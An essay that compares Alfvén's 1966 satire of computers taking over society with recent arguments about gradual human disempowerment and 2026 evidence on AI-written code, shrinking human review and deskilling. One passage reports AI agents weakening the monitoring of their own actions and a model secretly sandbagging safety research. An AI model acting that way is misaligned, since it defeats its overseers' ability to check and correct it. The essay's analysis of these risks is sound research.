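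The Great Disaster fits Kasirzadeh's account better than that of Kulveit and colleagues, which doesn't require a crash. Kasirzadeh describes small faults that spread through connected systems, amplify each other and push a weakened society past a threshold. Alfvén's explanation that begins with one computer's faulty signal follows this pattern closely.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a small real example. On 6 May 2010, trading algorithms helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off the American stock market, which fell and rebounded within half an hour. The crash was sudden, but traders had taken years to automate the market. Alfvén's survivors also get their civilisation back eventually, so his disaster is not the unrecoverable collapse that Kasirzadeh has in mind. The things that weaken his society also differ from those in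 Kasirzadeh's account, because most are conveniences that people enjoyed.

The endings differ most. In the 2025 argument, people can lose land and energy simply because someone else pays more, without anyone deciding to get rid of them. Alfvén's ending depends on supercomputers that are considering the future of mankind and will eventually decide it. Cost matters to them, as it does in a market, but they could still choose to be generous, and the story's historian is counting on that.

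### Objections and replies

One objection to the argument is that new technology has usually made people better off and given them new work, so AI might do the same. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people benefited because economies and states needed them, and that AI could remove that need. The story is an interesting test of the objection because Alfvén's displaced workers do find new jobs and live better, but still lose control. Full employment delays that loss only as long as the computers depend on the work people do.

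Another objection is that people might notice what is happening and agree to stop. Kulveit and colleagues answer that pressures in one area spread to the others, so voters who want to protect human jobs face companies with ever more money to spend on changing their minds. Christiano adds that there may never be a clear moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't show that agreement is impossible, and Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene. The objection is stronger against Alfvén's story, because his citizens face no rich opponents or foreign rivals. For a long time, little except their own contentment prevents them from switching off their automatic voters.

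Kulveit and colleagues also argue that states, markets and culture can't be relied on to keep each other in check, because influence between them can work in either direction. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes. The checks fail for a simpler reason in Alfvén's world, where firms, courts, parliament and the civil service all end up running on connected computers, so no independent institutions remain to check each other.

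People might keep their influence by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's counterexample of the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example only partly supports their argument, because the aristocrats lost power to other people, who were better at running factories. Alfvén hardly discusses ownership.

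One commenter on Christiano's post complained that such quiet descriptions mislead readers into thinking no robot armies are involved. People could take back control by force unless the relevant armed forces were automated too. Kulveit and colleagues include automated police and armies. Alfvén's world has disarmed, but his computers could defeat a revolt by halting production, which would be as effective as armed force against people who can't feed themselves.

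The most thorough criticism is *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), published in August 2026 from the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes technology as pushing society in one direction while people look on, with feedback loops that only make matters worse. In Jedlička's view, people tend to resist, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–12 and farm labourers did in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may organise better. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies into groups that depend on it and groups that it has harmed, with open conflict between them.

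Jedlička also doubts that the change would be uniform. The United States, China and the European Union have different laws and institutions, and AI will spread through them at different speeds. Above all, people act on what they believe is coming. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, but a prediction of disempowerment could provoke people into preventing it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in which the expectation of advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the technology.

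This is a good argument that the decline would not be smooth, but a weaker argument that it would not happen. As Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacks. Kulveit and colleagues had also considered uneven progress, warning that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least influence. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that people could lose control permanently. The two sides disagree mainly about whether resistance would come early enough and aim at the right target, and neither can settle that from historical examples.

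Much of the criticism applies even more strongly to Alfvén. His historian states that technology is universal by nature and that every country therefore developed in the same way. The only variety is in the names, such as the Complete Freedom People's Democracy and His Majesty's Complete Freedom Democracy. Alfvén presents this technological determinism as a joke, but the plot depends on it. The story also has little organised resistance, apart from the conservatives who oppose the neurototal and the ministers who try to get their power back.

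Alfvén does, however, include the kind of correction that Jedlička finds missing. After the Great Disaster, the survivors change course because of an unproven explanation, as Jedlička expects people to do. They blame the officials, so they give the officials' work to the computers.

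## Which steps in the story match AI in 2026 and which belong to the 1960s

Alfvén's company manager loses control of his firm when he starts acting on forecasts he can't check. Software is the best place to look for the same step in 2026, because AI writes much of the code and researchers have measured how much of it people still review.

### Work that people check less and less

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed in a stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to a Chinese news report on the filing, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

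Such percentages depend on what people count as code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the share of merged code was nearer 50% at the time, and came close to 90% only by including code such as single-use scripts. The 2026 figure covers contributions to the codebase, so it probably reflects a real change.

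Writing code is also different from deciding what to build. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led an estimated 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. In an earlier experiment at the company, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

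Most users are still at an earlier stage of the manager's story. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

Outsiders can check these figures only in part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the increase. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment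 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of this evidence.

During the same weeks, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, a step nobody in Alfvén's book suggests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does and how well people oversee its actions.

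None of this shows whether people still check the work. The best evidence on that comes from a different company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes). The study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44, but the study's main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, about a 1.5-fold increase.

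The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. Late in the study, the firm began approving some changes automatically. Its target counted only merged pull requests, so it reflected the doubling but not the change in who checked the code.

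This is close to what happens to Alfvén's manager, except that the reviewers could have understood most of the code if they'd had time to read it. They may also have been right to read less. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, and changes written by AI got slightly more human comments than others of the same size. But these measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain later. The firm also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so it isn't typical.

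Managers increased their output of code the most, by about 86%, apparently because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. This result is the opposite of what happens in Alfvén's book, where managers are left with business trips.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a less dramatic pattern in a larger data set, which covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People kept reviewing about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both kinds of change. People can therefore keep formally reviewing changes while paying less attention to them.

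### Oversight that relaxes in stages

Managers in the book leave decisions to the computer while they are on holiday and never take them back. Utah has planned a similar reduction in human oversight. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

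The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, and the physicians never stop checking altogether. Utah also set the stages publicly, whereas Alfvén's manager drifts into his. The pilot is too new to show whether the prescriptions are good or whether a weekly sample would catch a rare mistake. But Utah's government has accepted the reasoning Alfvén describes, that a good record justifies less supervision. The pilot hasn't yet tested the more important question of whether the government would restore supervision after a bad month.

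### Lost skills

Alfvén's nullity school leaves people unable to manage when the computers fail. The nearest medical evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without the tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards.

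The drop is worrying, but the study wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of it. It also doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether practice would reverse it. Pupils at the nullity school may never learn anything, and no study of experienced specialists who have already learned the skill can measure that.

People can also hand over their own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to check about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which it might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements for the user or direct the user's actions. Two of the four authors had also worked on "Gradual Disempowerment". They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though it was more common when the subject was personal, such as relationships. Users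 tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, which fits Alfvén's contented citizens. But the study measured what conversations could lead to, and couldn't follow users to find out what happened afterwards.

The effect on jobs is more mixed than in the book. Anthropic calculated what would remain of various occupations without the tasks that Claude already performs. Travel agents would lose complex planning and be left selling tickets and collecting payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and spend more time negotiating contracts. The calculation doesn't measure anyone's ability.

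### An AI minister in Albania

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would take charge of public procurement. Diella had started as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, which would become free of corruption.

Legally, Diella doesn't decide anything on its own authority. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating it, so any decision it produced would be his. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight. The title is therefore little evidence of how much officials rely on Diella's recommendations, or whether they would dare to overrule one.

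In Alfvén's joke about the gilded Government Machine, ministers keep their titles after computers have taken over the work. Albania has done the reverse, giving a computer the title and leaving the authority with a politician. It could still become more like the book if Rama or a later prime minister approved Diella's choices without examining them.

### The court tapes

The punched tapes in "The New Jurisprudence" record each trial completely, but no defendant could read them. Engineers can likewise record every number inside an AI model while it produces an answer, but the record is useless to an ordinary reader.

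The difficulty is greater in 2026. Each hole in Alfvén's tape stands for a definite instruction or figure, so a patient enough reader could find the error. A modern model has no list of instructions for its judgements. Training on examples adjusts billions of numbers, and no single number has to correspond to a rule or a fact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's researchers were moving away from trying to explain models fully, because a complete account of their mechanisms had proved difficult.

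They have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring. Lindsey adds that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Alfvén's courts never try anything similar. An obvious remedy would be a second computer that read the tapes for the defendant, though the defendant would then have to trust that computer.

### Assumptions from the computers of 1966

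The book's central computers direct production for the whole world. AI in 2026 depends on very large data centres that a few companies own, so Alfvén was partly right about concentration. But competing companies run different models, people can run others on their own machines, and no common plan connects them. A failure can still spread where many organisations use the same product. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, which they could do because the rest of the world's computers were working.

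Alfvén also imagines that people write the rules. His translating machine stores a dictionary and a list of idioms. A wiring diagram shows that his ministers have been abolished, but they don't understand it. His chess computer does learn a little, by remembering bad positions and avoiding them. But he mainly attributes a machine's intelligence to how many parts it has and how engineers connect them.

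The historian ranks brains and computers by a "coefficient of combination", on which the first computers score lower than a dog. In the story, a supercomputer overtakes humans once it has about as many components as a brain has active synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Researchers in 2026 also count the adjustable numbers in a model, and adding more has often improved performance. But training matters too, and a newer model can beat a much larger older one, so researchers judge models mainly by what they can do. Alfvén was right that the early computers' skill at arithmetic was little evidence of abilities that come easily to animals, such as following a trail.

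Alfvén's prediction about reliability was less accurate. In the story, the manager can be sure that the computer "was always right", so it is reasonable for him to hand over decisions as long as he only wants profit. Only the machines with circuits for initiative behave erratically, and they don't run anything important. But in 2026 the same general-purpose model can write a poem, make up a fact and operate a company's software.

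The historian also trusts the computers because they have no desire for power. In 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own actions and that one of its models had secretly done worse work on safety research. These cases show that a machine with no need to compete for electricity can still work against the people supervising it, though they don't prove that the systems want power. Alfvén's story almost completely leaves out this danger.

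### Programmers, chips and repairs

Programmers and maintenance men are the last important workers in the book. In reality, AI began to do programming early, partly because programmers had published huge amounts of code for it to learn from and computers can test much code automatically. He and colleagues' study shows that programmers still have jobs, but training as one no longer looks like a safe way to escape automation.

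Alfvén was more accurate about automation creating additional work. In an earlier staff survey by Anthropic, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and said that 27% of the work they did with it wouldn't otherwise have been done. These are self-reports from staff at an AI company, so they are weak evidence about employment elsewhere.

The maintenance men in Alfvén's story are less dated than its programmers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model on about 16,000 chips. In 54 days the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of these stops, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. This resembles the automatic maintenance in the book, except that a person still has to replace the broken part.

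Building a computer depends on people much more. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and those machines need parts from many other firms. Engineers run the chip factories, miners and chemical workers supply the materials, and builders and electricians connect data centres to power stations, which have their own staff. AI helps design chips and control some of this equipment, but no group of computers can turn ore into another computer, as Alfvén's supercomputers do, or keep its electricity running for long without people.

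People therefore still have the implicit control that comes from the computers' need for their labour, but it is unevenly distributed. A strike at a chip factory could affect AI worldwide, while most of the people whose jobs AI changes do not make or repair it. They have to rely on voting, buying and protest, or on support from the specialists who do.

### Jokes about Sweden

Some passages that look like predictions were jokes about Sweden in the 1960s. In the tale, the "crammerschool" gives way to the unity school, then the basic school, and finally the nullity school. Swedish politicians had begun trials of a unity school around 1950, and parliament adopted the nine-year basic school in 1962. Alfvén added the step from unity to nullity, or from one to zero. He was mocking reformers who thought that pupils had to learn too many facts, and computers let him take their argument to its extreme.

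Alfvén also uses the Government Machine to satirise Swedish politics. Until 1975 Swedish governments formally took their decisions in the name of the King in Council, although the king had long since lost any real power over them. Alfvén's ministers sign a tape that computers have already finished with, and then present it to the monarch. A Swedish reader in 1966 would have recognised the procedure and seen that the ministers had become as ceremonial as the king. The historian's remark about a governing party that officially wants a republic but rallies around the monarchy also fits the Social Democrats, who governed Sweden at the time.

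In these passages Alfvén took habits he disliked and exaggerated them until they became absurd, so he shouldn't get credit for forecasting chatbots in schools or Albania's minister. The same is true of the endless growth of government departments, an idea he borrowed from Parkinson that doesn't depend on computers. But a satirist can still be right about how people justify a change. If facts are always available, someone will argue that children needn't learn them, and this argument is much more persuasive now than it was in 1966.

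### Does hindsight pick the hits?

A sceptic could fairly object that any old book full of gadgets will contain some that later appeared, and that readers remember those and forget the rest. Including the story's failed predictions is the obvious way to test this.

| In the book | In 2026 |
|---|---|
| A wrist device sends the wearer's pulse and temperature to a health centre | Smartwatches measure the pulse and can share it, but wearing one is voluntary |
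| People speak to each other across languages through computers | Phones and computers can do this for many languages |
| People work, shop and study from home | Many do, but most jobs and schools still require attendance |
| The big cities empty and become tourist attractions | Cities have kept growing |
| Factories make nearly all food | Farms still produce most of it |
| Computers abolish governments and war | Both continue |
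| People live in bases on the Moon and Mars | Nobody lives on either |

The book's correct predictions are less impressive than they look, since engineers were already working on machine translation and remote monitoring of patients in 1966. The wrong ones are hard to count because the historian, who dates the first computer to the microsecond, gives hardly any dates for what follows. A defender of the book can always say that events such as the emptying of the cities are still to come, and this alone is a good reason not to treat the book as a forecast.

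The book is more accurate about how people hand over control, which can be tested without dates. Alfvén describes people who stop checking work because there is too much of it, and He and colleagues measured something very similar at a company they had not chosen for its resemblance to the novel. But in hindsight, we can pick modern cases that fit the book as easily as we can pick old gadgets. The steadier review rates in the larger data set and the managers who went back to writing code are evidence against him. So would be hospitals and companies that adopted AI without any loss of skill or supervision, but these are less likely to be studied.
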